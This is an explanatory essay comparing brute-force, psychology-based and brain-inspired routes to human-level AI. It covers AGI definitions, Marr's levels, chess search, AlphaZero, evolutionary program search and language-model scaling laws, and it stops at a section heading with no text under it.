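# Three Routes to Human-Level AI: Brute-Force Computation, Cognitive Psychology and Brain-Inspired Hybrids

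## What human-level AI means and what separates the three routes

Human-level artificial intelligence, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people do, about as well as they can. People have tried three routes to building one, which differ in where the design comes from. The brute-force route uses general methods of search or learning, with very large amounts of computation and little built-in theory of the mind. The cognitive-psychology route uses programs that carry out the mental processes psychologists have identified in people. The brain-inspired hybrid route combines selected mechanisms copied from the brain with engineered or psychological parts.

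How far any of them has come depends partly on what counts as human-level, and researchers do not agree about that.

### Why definitions differ

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, on psychological test batteries and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions left it open for lack of evidence about machines replacing workers. The exact verdicts deserve some caution because the author alone chose and scored the definitions, but the definitions clearly measure different things.

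Definitions of human-level AI differ first in the range of tasks they cover. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed list of ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of a total score. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of statistical work on mental tests. In October 2025, the language model GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

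"Human-level" also leaves open which human is meant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" fixes no reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or a standard budget of time and resources. Hendrycks and colleagues stipulate that the standard is one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge of all such adults. They call AI that meets this standard human-level, as opposed to "economy-level".

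Some expert surveys also include cost, defining the goal as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched a person at everything but cost ten times the wage would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not this one. The wording of the question also has a large effect on experts' forecasts. Aguilera Briones reports that their median date for machines that meet the surveys' definition is 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027, while their median date for the full automation of labour is 2116. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job, so the two answers probably don't reflect one settled view.

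The definitions differ most on whether to include physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave it out because they want to measure the mind, not its motors and sensors. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises Hassabis's wording for the same omission, since people also walk. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" whose sample jobs, listed in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), range from computer programmer and geographer to dishwasher and roofer's helper. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes two tests. One is for a robot that looks after an ageing man at home, including helping him in and out of bed. The other is for a planner without a body that must design a dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one, which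 a system could do very well while being useless as a carer.

A definition of human-level AI that covers only cognitive tasks and ignores cost is easier to meet. It is also more useful for comparing designs, because human wages and robot hardware have little to do with where a mind's design comes from.

### Where the design comes from

The Logic Theorist is an early product of the cognitive-psychology route. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed it in the 1950s to find proofs in logic. As the psychologist Tom Griffiths says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, it came from thinking about how human mathematicians develop proofs.

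DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, is an example of the brute-force route. Its builders did not program it with human strategy. It improved by playing against itself, using reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) puts the number of games at more than 5 million.

In 2010 Hassabis, then a neuroscience researcher at University College London, gave HMAX as an example of a brain-inspired system. HMAX is a program from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT that recognises objects in images with layers modelled on the visual system. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), Hassabis says he wants the algorithms the brain uses, not the details of spiking neurons, synapses or brain chemistry. He expected to run those algorithms quite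 differently in silicon. He also ruled out whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain from a detailed scan, because he thought it was at least 50 years away from producing AGI.

This is one way to sort the field, and other writers have cut it differently. Nilsson's 2008 lecture lists six things AI had tried:

- programming activities that seem to require intelligence, such as playing games;
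- programming processes that seem to be involved in intelligence, such as search, logical reasoning and learning;
- imitating the brain;
- simulating simple organisms;
- simulating evolution;
- educating child-like programs.

Nilsson's list has no entry for brute force, though brute-force methods appear in different parts of it. Search and learning are among the processes, neural networks are under the brain, and genetic algorithms, which search by variation and selection, are under evolution. Brute force has no entry of its own because Nilsson sorted by what the programmer was trying to reproduce, and programmers don't try to reproduce an amount of computation.

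Rathi also has three categories, but they are brain emulation, cognitive architectures (programs that state the fixed parts of a mind and run them together) and AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of length *l* bits the weight 2^(−*l*), so that shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is the extreme case of brute force, since it uses unlimited computation and no psychology. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to consider. Hutter's cut-down version, with a maximum length *l* and a time limit *t*, needs on the order of *t* · 2^*l* steps, so every extra bit of length doubles the number of steps.

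Some programs don't fit any of the three routes well. Hao Wang wrote one that proved every logic theorem in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, nearly 400 of them according to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, part of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth. Wang published it in 1960, a few years after the Logic Theorist, and took his methods from mathematical logic. He didn't need a theory of how mathematicians think or, by later standards, much computation.

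### Marr's levels

David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. He illustrated the distinction with a supermarket cash register.

A cash register adds prices, and Marr wanted to explain why it adds rather than, say, multiplies. His explanation was that addition matches what shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper pays for them all at once or in two piles. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it to zero. Mathematicians can prove that these conditions define addition. Marr used the term "computational theory" for this kind of account, which explains both what a machine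 computes and why.

The procedure depends on how the machine represents numbers. Suppose a bill has two items, at 37 and 25 cents. In decimal notation, 7 and 5 make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1; then 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6, and the total is 62. In binary, the steps are different, but 100101 plus 11001 gives 111110, which is also 62.

The hardware can be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It ran the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

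Each route asks the builder to know something different.

| Route | The problem | The procedure | The hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | The builder states a goal or a score | Search or training finds it | Any sufficiently fast computer |
| Cognitive psychology | The builder analyses the task people face | The builder programs the steps people go through | Any suitable computer |
| Brain-inspired hybrid | The builder analyses the task, with hints from the brain | The builder takes some steps from the brain and engineers the rest | Usually ordinary chips |
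| Whole brain emulation | The builder need not know it | The builder need not know it | The builder simulates the brain's own hardware in detail |

One could build a cash register by brute force by collecting a million receipts and training a network until its totals matched the printed ones. The builders might never learn whether the network carries digits when it adds. Builders taking the psychological route would watch cashiers, write down their steps and program those.

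Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, which favors attempts to move the brain's algorithms onto chips. Critics of AI often objected that brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. Marr replied that this is a difference of procedure, and that a programmer can rewrite anything parallel as a serial program. But he also warned that recordings from neurons can easily mislead researchers about the brain's algorithms until they have a clear idea of what the brain needs to compute.

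### Birds and aeroplanes

Many people in AI think it is a mistake to focus so much on people and brains, and they cite the history of flight. Hayes and Ford made this argument in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). Early inventors put beaks on their machines and tried to make the wings flap. Hayes and Ford think this made sense when nobody knew how birds flew, because copying as much of the bird as possible could at least show which features mattered. But they say the technology advanced rapidly only after its builders gave up imitation, and they conclude that AI should likewise stop trying to produce something indistinguishable from a person.

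Griffiths (2017), in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, accepts that engineers achieved flight without copying birds, but rejects the conclusion that AI researchers have nothing to learn from minds. Aerodynamics constrains both birds and jets, so someone who studies wings can learn about aerodynamics and use that knowledge to build something without feathers. Marr had made a similar point against his fellow neuroscientists, arguing that one cannot understand bird flight by studying only feathers. In the AI Impacts conversation, Griffiths names three aspects of the mind that engineers might learn from: neurons as computing units, the efficient strategies people use, and the abstract structure of the problems they solve. He expects to find the equivalent of aerodynamics in the structure of the problems.

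His work on causes is an example. People start with a strong expectation that a cause will make its effect very likely, so they can settle on a causal link after a few examples. A standard statistical test makes no such assumption and checks only for some dependence between two variables, so it needs more data. An engineer could build people's expectation into a machine without copying neurons.

Griffiths's reply shows that studying minds need not be a waste of time, but it does less to show that minds are the best place to look, since engineers can also learn aerodynamics from a wind tunnel. An expectation about causes is also far from a general theory of intelligence. Brooks doubts the analogy with flight for the same reason. He says the Wright brothers succeeded because they saw that the missing piece was control of the aircraft in flight, whereas AI is missing at least a hundred such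 pieces. He also disputes the claim that aircraft owe nothing to birds. Bird flight influenced the Wrights in several ways, and later study of flying animals gave jets their upturned wingtips. He adds that no aircraft yet lets a person fly up and perch in a tree.

The analogy fits brute force badly. Hayes and Ford wanted engineers to find the principles and build from them, and training a network on a million receipts also skips that step.

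### What a theory must supply before anyone can build from it

The cognitive-psychology route needs a theory, but a theory that explains a task well may not show how to build a program that performs it. Marr complained that AI researchers had for too long accepted a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, even when the only way to find out whether it could handle a new case was to run it. A builder can accept a program without a theory, but cannot finish the project with a theory that has no algorithm. Marr's model of a computational theory was Noam Chomsky's grammar, which specifies the correct analysis of an English sentence and leaves open how a listener arrives at it. The computer scientist Terry Winograd objected that nobody could make the theory run on a computer. Marr answered, correctly, that finding the algorithm is a separate job, but that job is most of a builder's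 work.

Before anyone can build a system from a theory, the theory must specify each part closely enough that a programmer can write the code without inventing the important steps. It must also specify what passes between the parts, in what form, and what happens when they conflict.

The housefly comes close to meeting both. Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen spent 14 years working out how the fly steers by sight, and found about five rigid, independent systems. If the visual field expands fast enough, the fly lands, and when its feet touch a surface, its wings lose power. To steer left and right, the fly reduces its whole visual input to two terms, one that depends on the target's angle in the visual field and one that depends on how fast that angle is changing. Marr guessed that landing and tracking together made up about 60% of fly vision. Given the measured curves, a programmer could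 write these systems in an afternoon, and because they are independent, joining them takes little extra theory.

Human abilities are not so easily separated. Checking a bill takes sight, reading, arithmetic and a memory of what went into the basket. Lloyd Watts's 2012 computer model of hearing shows how a system can have good parts and still fall short. It could pick out one speaker from several, but according to Rathi it ran its different representations of sound in parallel without integrating them. Nilsson asked his students twice, once about skills and once about processes, whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI, and he left the question open both times.

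### Where the routes overlap

Neural networks began as models of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and showed that such units could form the basis of a general-purpose computer. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network that learned from examples, followed in the 1950s. In 2008 Nilsson still classified neural networks as a way of imitating the brain. His example was a 1987 program that learned to read English text aloud. Training changed the strengths of its connections to make its pronunciation more accurate.

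Today's large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, descend from that work and still learn by adjusting connection strengths. However, their builders have relied far more on additional data and computation than on new findings about neurons, so the models belong mainly to the brute-force route. Hendrycks and colleagues use a psychological theory of human abilities to grade these networks, though no psychologist designed them. Researchers also move between routes. Hassabis was looking for the brain's algorithms in 2010 and soon afterwards co-founded the company that built AlphaZero.

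## Brute force by search

A search program generates its options, works out what could follow from each, scores the results and takes the option that leads to the best score. The procedure applies to chess, logic and route planning, and early AI researchers gave it a great deal of attention. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, named five main research areas. One was search, and three others (pattern recognition, learning and planning) were ways of controlling search, according to Brooks in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*. Search needs controlling because the number of possibilities grows quickly.

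### Looking ahead in chess

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the procedure for chess with a small example. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Each position gets a number, and higher numbers are better for White. If Black always picks the reply with the lowest number, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first. This rule, called minimax, works the same way at any depth.

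In principle, a machine could play perfectly by applying the rule all the way to checkmate, but Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves by each side, a game can go about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35. A ply is one move by one side. If every position offers *W* moves, a search *D* plies deep ends in *W*^*D* positions. With 35 moves per position, a four-ply search ends in 35^4, or about 1.5 million, positions, and an eight-ply search ends in more than 2 trillion.

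Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose a program searching Shannon's example has already found that White's first move is worth +1. It turns to the second move and finds that one of Black's replies leaves White at −7. It can skip the other replies, since Black would only choose one of them if it were worse still for White. This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer. It saves the most when the program happens to examine the best move first every time. The number of final positions then falls from *W*^*D* to *W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round *D*/2 up and down. For chess this gives:

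| Depth in plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 billion |

Pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach with the same effort, and good programs have come within about 50% of the ideal. The ChessProgramming.org article *Alpha Beta* quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who thought that human players also prune this way, although Shannon, Turing and other early chess programmers had missed it.

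Even perfect pruning would leave about 10^62 positions in a full game of 80 plies, so the program has to stop early and estimate who is winning. Shannon's illustrative formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. A player with four extra legal moves and a rook against a bishop would be ahead by 5 − 3 + 0.4, or 2.4 points. Shannon based the numbers on players' experience and called his smaller coefficients rough estimates.

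Stopping the search early can cause errors. If it ends after White takes a queen but before Black takes one back, the formula puts White far ahead. Programs therefore extend the search until the captures are over. Marsland describes a fault that is harder to fix, the horizon effect, in which a program makes pointless delaying moves that push an unavoidable loss beyond the depth it can search. In his example, a program searching eight plies gives up four pawns and scores the queen as saved, when the queen is lost anyway.

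Shannon expected a program that examined every move to be slow and weak, and preferred one that examined only plausible moves. For decades he was wrong. *Type A Strategy*, also on ChessProgramming.org, explains that programmers struggled to write rules that reliably excluded implausible moves, whereas examining every move with alpha-beta pruning worked very well from the 1970s onwards.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

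IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It had 480 specialised chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. At that speed, searching 12 plies deep would take about 18 seconds with perfect pruning and more than 500 years without pruning.

Deep Blue's speed let it search deeply, but much of its judgement came from people who knew chess. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute the machine's success partly to a complex evaluation function and to search extensions, which follow some lines further than others. The designers wanted the chips to include every evaluation term in the chess books, and they added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players.

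In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described AlphaZero, which replaced the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. For any position, the network produced a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. The search used both to guide its simulations. During training, it simulated 800 lines of play before each move, favouring moves that the network rated highly, that had led to good positions, or that it had seldom tried. The program converted the number of times it had tried each move into a second, usually better, set of probabilities, **π**, and chose its move from those.

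At the end of each game the result, *z*, was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced. The third penalises large values of the network's parameters, θ, with a strength set by the constant *c*. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the network.

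AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training. Its full chess training run lasted nine hours and 44 million games, above the 5 million that Rathi gives as a minimum. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

The two counts don't compare total computation. Each of AlphaZero's positions needed a pass through a large network, and the programs ran on different kinds of chip. AlphaZero also did much of its computing before the match, when DeepMind used 5,000 of its own processors just to generate the training games. But the result does support Shannon's preference for selective search. Programmers had failed to write down which moves were worth examining, and AlphaZero learned this through training.

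The method also worked for other games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, says that nobody ever found successful handwritten rules for judging positions in Go, and it calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong. "General" refers to the algorithm, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

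They also list the knowledge that remained. The network's inputs and outputs matched the grid structure of the board, and the program had the exact rules, which it used to work out the position after every imagined move. Having a perfect simulator is a large advantage. The planner of Brooks's dialysis ward has no exact rules for predicting what happens when a door is moved, and would have to learn a model of the ward or do without one.

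### Searching every possible program

If the rules are unknown, a machine could in theory search for them as well. Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal version of this in the 1960s. His method, Solomonoff induction, takes every program that fits the data, gives each program of length *l* bits a weight of 2^(−*l*), and combines their predictions using those weights. Hutter's AIXI weights programs the same way.

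Suppose the data are 01 repeated ten times. One program, say 15 bits long, prints 01 forever. Another, 35 bits long, prints these 20 digits and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2^20 times the weight, so counting only these two programs, the method makes 0 about a million times as likely as 1 to be the next digit. AIXI uses predictions of this kind to choose its actions.

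Neither is computable, and a faster computer would not help, because some programs run forever without printing the next digit and no general test can identify them all in advance.

Leonid Levin's 1973 search method gets around this for problems whose solutions a machine can check, and it needs no other knowledge of the problem. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length *l* a share 2^(−*l*) of the running time, so a program that never stops can't hold up the others. If some program of length *l* finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, Levin search finds one within roughly *t* · 2^*l* steps.

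That guarantee sounds better than it is. Take a solver that needs 1,000 steps, and a computer that carries out a billion steps a second:

| Length of the solver | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 21 bits | 2 seconds |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10^16 years |

A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text. Few useful programs are that short, and a computer a million times faster could search programs only 20 bits longer. Each extra bit of program length also doubles the computation in Hutter's cut-down AIXI, which has to repeat it for every decision. In Marr's terms, AIXI specifies the problem but leaves the procedure almost entirely open. It defines the best choice for an agent that starts with those weights, but a builder still has to find another way to make that choice.

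Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, make the same complaint about perception. A picture can contain millions of bits, and a direct search for the program that generates it would have far more than 10^100,000 candidates. They also doubt that time-limited AIXI is ideal even on its own terms. When two such agents play rock-paper-scissors, the one with more computation can predict the other's moves and win, although a simple player that moved at random would break even on average.

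Potapov and colleagues propose keeping the universal search and speeding it up with "cognitive bias", meaning built-in expectations and shortcuts modelled on human perception, planning, memory and attention. The bias would make some programs easier to find without ruling any out. They expect it to be so large that it might almost hide the universal core. They argue for this one cognitive function at a time and leave much of the mathematics to later work, so the paper is better evidence of the difficulty than of a solution. If they are right, though, even the most general form of brute force would need to draw on psychology.

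### Simulated evolution

Biological evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, and programmers can imitate it. They start with a population of random designs, score each one, keep the best and copy them with random changes, sometimes combining parts of two designs. Then they repeat the scoring, selection and copying. Because the changes are random, only the scoring gives the search a direction.

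How well search works depends heavily on whether a partly good design scores better than a bad one. Suppose a row of 100 switches has one correct setting. If the score is the number of switches set correctly, a program can start with half of them wrong, flip one at random, keep the change if the score improves, and expect to finish after about 450 tries. If the score is 1 for the complete setting and 0 for everything else, a correct flip doesn't raise the score unless it completes the setting, so the program has to search through 2^100 settings, about 10^30.

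Survival is more like the second kind of score than one might expect. Potapov and colleagues point out that a goal of staying alive has only two values, alive and dead, and that a single agent can't learn from its own death. A population can learn from its members' deaths because the survivors carry on. In their account, pain, pleasure and the emotions are shortcuts that evolution found, which warn an animal that it is nearing death while it can still act.

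A simulation meant to repeat the evolution of intelligence would need some form of genes and a process that grows a brain and a body from them. Each creature would have to live long enough in the simulated world to learn and to show how well its brain worked. The world would have to reward intelligence, which probably means including other creatures that compete, cooperate and become cleverer themselves. The computation needed depends on how much biology a programmer could leave out. That is surely a lot, including most of the chemistry of digestion, but nobody knows exactly how much.

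Evolutionary search on smaller problems has become much stronger since large language models began proposing the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a population of computer programs and uses language models to modify them. It runs and scores the modified programs, then puts the best back into the population. The models' parameters stay fixed, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes. Most random changes to a program break it, whereas a model trained on human code tends to suggest changes a programmer might try. This means the search is no longer blind, but it depends on what people have already written.

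AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48. Applying the new method repeatedly to the blocks of a large *N* × *N* matrix reduces the work from about *N*^2.807 to about *N*^2.792. The gain is small, but the record had stood for more than fifty years. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix problem, matched the best known result in 38 and improved on it in 14.

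Users can also evolve the search procedure itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), most of the evolving programs were procedures that searched for a mathematical object, and AlphaEvolve scored them by what they found. Language models take a lot of compute to run, so it makes sense to use them to design a good search and then have an ordinary program, which takes much less, run it many times.

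Other groups soon built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. By March 2026 the successors included CodeEvolve, for algorithms in general, and KernelFoundry, for code that runs on graphics processors (both cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026). The work on Zarankiewicz numbers, published in May 2026, builds on OpenEvolve to search for grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible without containing a forbidden pattern.

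People still set up each problem. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, the programmer provides instructions based on expert knowledge, a first version of the code, and an evaluator that scores every new version. Outside mathematics and programming, the evaluator is the hardest of these to supply. A computer can count multiplications in a fraction of a second, but nobody has written a program that scores how well a carer has looked after an old man, and without such a score the system can't select better versions.

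### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a famous case for preferring search and learning to human knowledge. He argues that general methods that use computation have been the most effective in 70 years of AI research, by a large margin, because the price of computation has kept falling. A researcher's computing power hardly changes over the few years of a typical project, so building in knowledge of the task is the obvious way to get better results. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge, which stops helping and can get in the way.

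Sutton's cases come from four fields:

- In chess, deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
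- In computer vision, trained networks displaced programs that searched for edges and other features chosen by hand.

He concludes that programs modelled on how researchers believe they think eventually lose out. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. This argument directly opposes the cognitive-psychology route.

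The chess case is weaker than Sutton suggests, because Deep Blue's evaluation function contained a lot of human chess knowledge. AlphaZero supports him better, because it did without that knowledge and beat a program that used it. In Go, AlphaZero also didn't use the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, which its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had used. AlphaZero still won 60 of their 100 games, but the two programs had different amounts of training, so the match can't show that the knowledge was useless.

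Critics of the lesson reply that search and learning succeeded because people gave them well-chosen structure. For example, Sutton himself writes that modern vision networks use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to detect an eye in one corner can detect it in another. Its designers built in their knowledge that objects stay the same when they move. Yet later in the essay, Sutton includes space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop trying to build in.

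Levin search is stronger evidence for the critics' point. It is about as general as a method can be, contains almost no human knowledge, and can use any amount of computation, yet it is useless for all but the shortest programs, so generality and computation can't be enough on their own. AlphaZero also had a network that suited the board, a training method that improved the whole network a little at a time, and the exact rules of the game. Sutton can answer that these are the general methods he has in mind and that none of them is a theory of how grandmasters think. That seems right, but it doesn't give builders a rule for telling helpful structure from structure that will get in the way.

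The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks for what range of problems this holds. In all of Sutton's cases, researchers could measure success easily, from the result of a game, the words in a recording or the label on a picture. His history gives good reason to bet against handwritten knowledge where such a measure exists and computation is getting cheaper, but much less reason where nobody can say how to score the result.

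## Brute force by training large networks

Large language models are trained to predict each word in a document from the words before it. The document already contains the right answers, so nobody has to write an evaluator to score the predictions. Developers can therefore apply huge amounts of computation to almost anything people have written down.

Most developers keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so anyone can follow a whole training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading companies but was trained in the same main stages.

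### Predicting the next token

Training starts with text cut into tokens and a network whose parameters are random numbers. The network takes a stretch of text as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates the error, or loss, as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.

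The program then works out a gradient for each parameter, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It moves the parameter a small distance in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, the step is:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 0.0006, one training step changes a parameter with a gradient of 0.2 from 0.5 to 0.49988. The Olmo model made about 8 million predictions before each step and took nearly 700,000 steps, for a total of 5.5 trillion tokens.

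Using a parameter on one token takes one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or *C* ≈ 6*ND* for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. For Olmo this gives about 10^24 FLOP. Training took about 45 days on up to 1,024 graphics chips (GPUs).

All this computation lowers the loss, but people still have to design the network, the data and the training schedule. Ettinger and colleagues chose a transformer, a type of network in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones. To reduce running costs, they limited three out of every four layers to the previous 4,096 tokens. They removed duplicate documents, repeated the better ones and converted scientific PDFs into plain text. They raised the learning rate for the first 2,000 steps and then slowly lowered it. They tested many of their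 choices about data on models with a billion parameters or fewer, because repeating the full run would be too expensive.

The model then trained in two short stages. The first used 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and worked answers. The second used another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, which raised the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000.

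### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with a fixed budget can train a bigger network or train on more text. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. With the published constants, the formula is

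*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937.

A developer with ten times the computation could multiply the parameters by ten, the tokens by ten, or both by √10 (about 3.2). The last column of this table uses constants from a later fit to the same experiments.

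| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the tokens | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Both times 3.2 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |

The published constants favour spending everything on tokens, which contradicts the paper's main conclusion that parameters and tokens should grow together. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that they had averaged the errors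 over their runs instead of adding them up, which caused the fitting program to stop too early. Rounding the exponents made the fit worse. The refit is

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366,

and it supports a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, as two other methods in the original paper had.

According to the refit, using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 0.05, which corresponds to raising the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. A perfect predictor would reach 16.2%.

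The ceiling is uncertain because *E* is hard to estimate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the formula to 217 of the smaller runs and gets an *E* of about 1.9. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula on runs bigger than those used to fit it and finds that it predicts their losses poorly, with errors that grow with the gap in computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as regularities within one family of experiments, not universal physical laws. A developer who changes the data or the network has to fit the constants again.

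### Why the loss does not predict abilities

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, used about as much computation as Chinchilla. The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993, only 0.056 higher than Chinchilla's. Yet on exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The formula could not have predicted these exceptions, because the loss is an average over all the text and very little text is about formal logic.

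It is also hard to predict when a model will gain an ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an answer is right only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Steady improvement on the steps would look like a sudden new ability. In 2021, 73 forecasters expected the best score on those exam questions to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla had passed that by March 2022.

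Ettinger and colleagues ran into this problem when testing designs on small models, which often do no better than chance at mathematics and code. They looked instead at the probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. This helps compare two training recipes, but it requires a list of tasks with known answers, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

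### Teaching the model to answer

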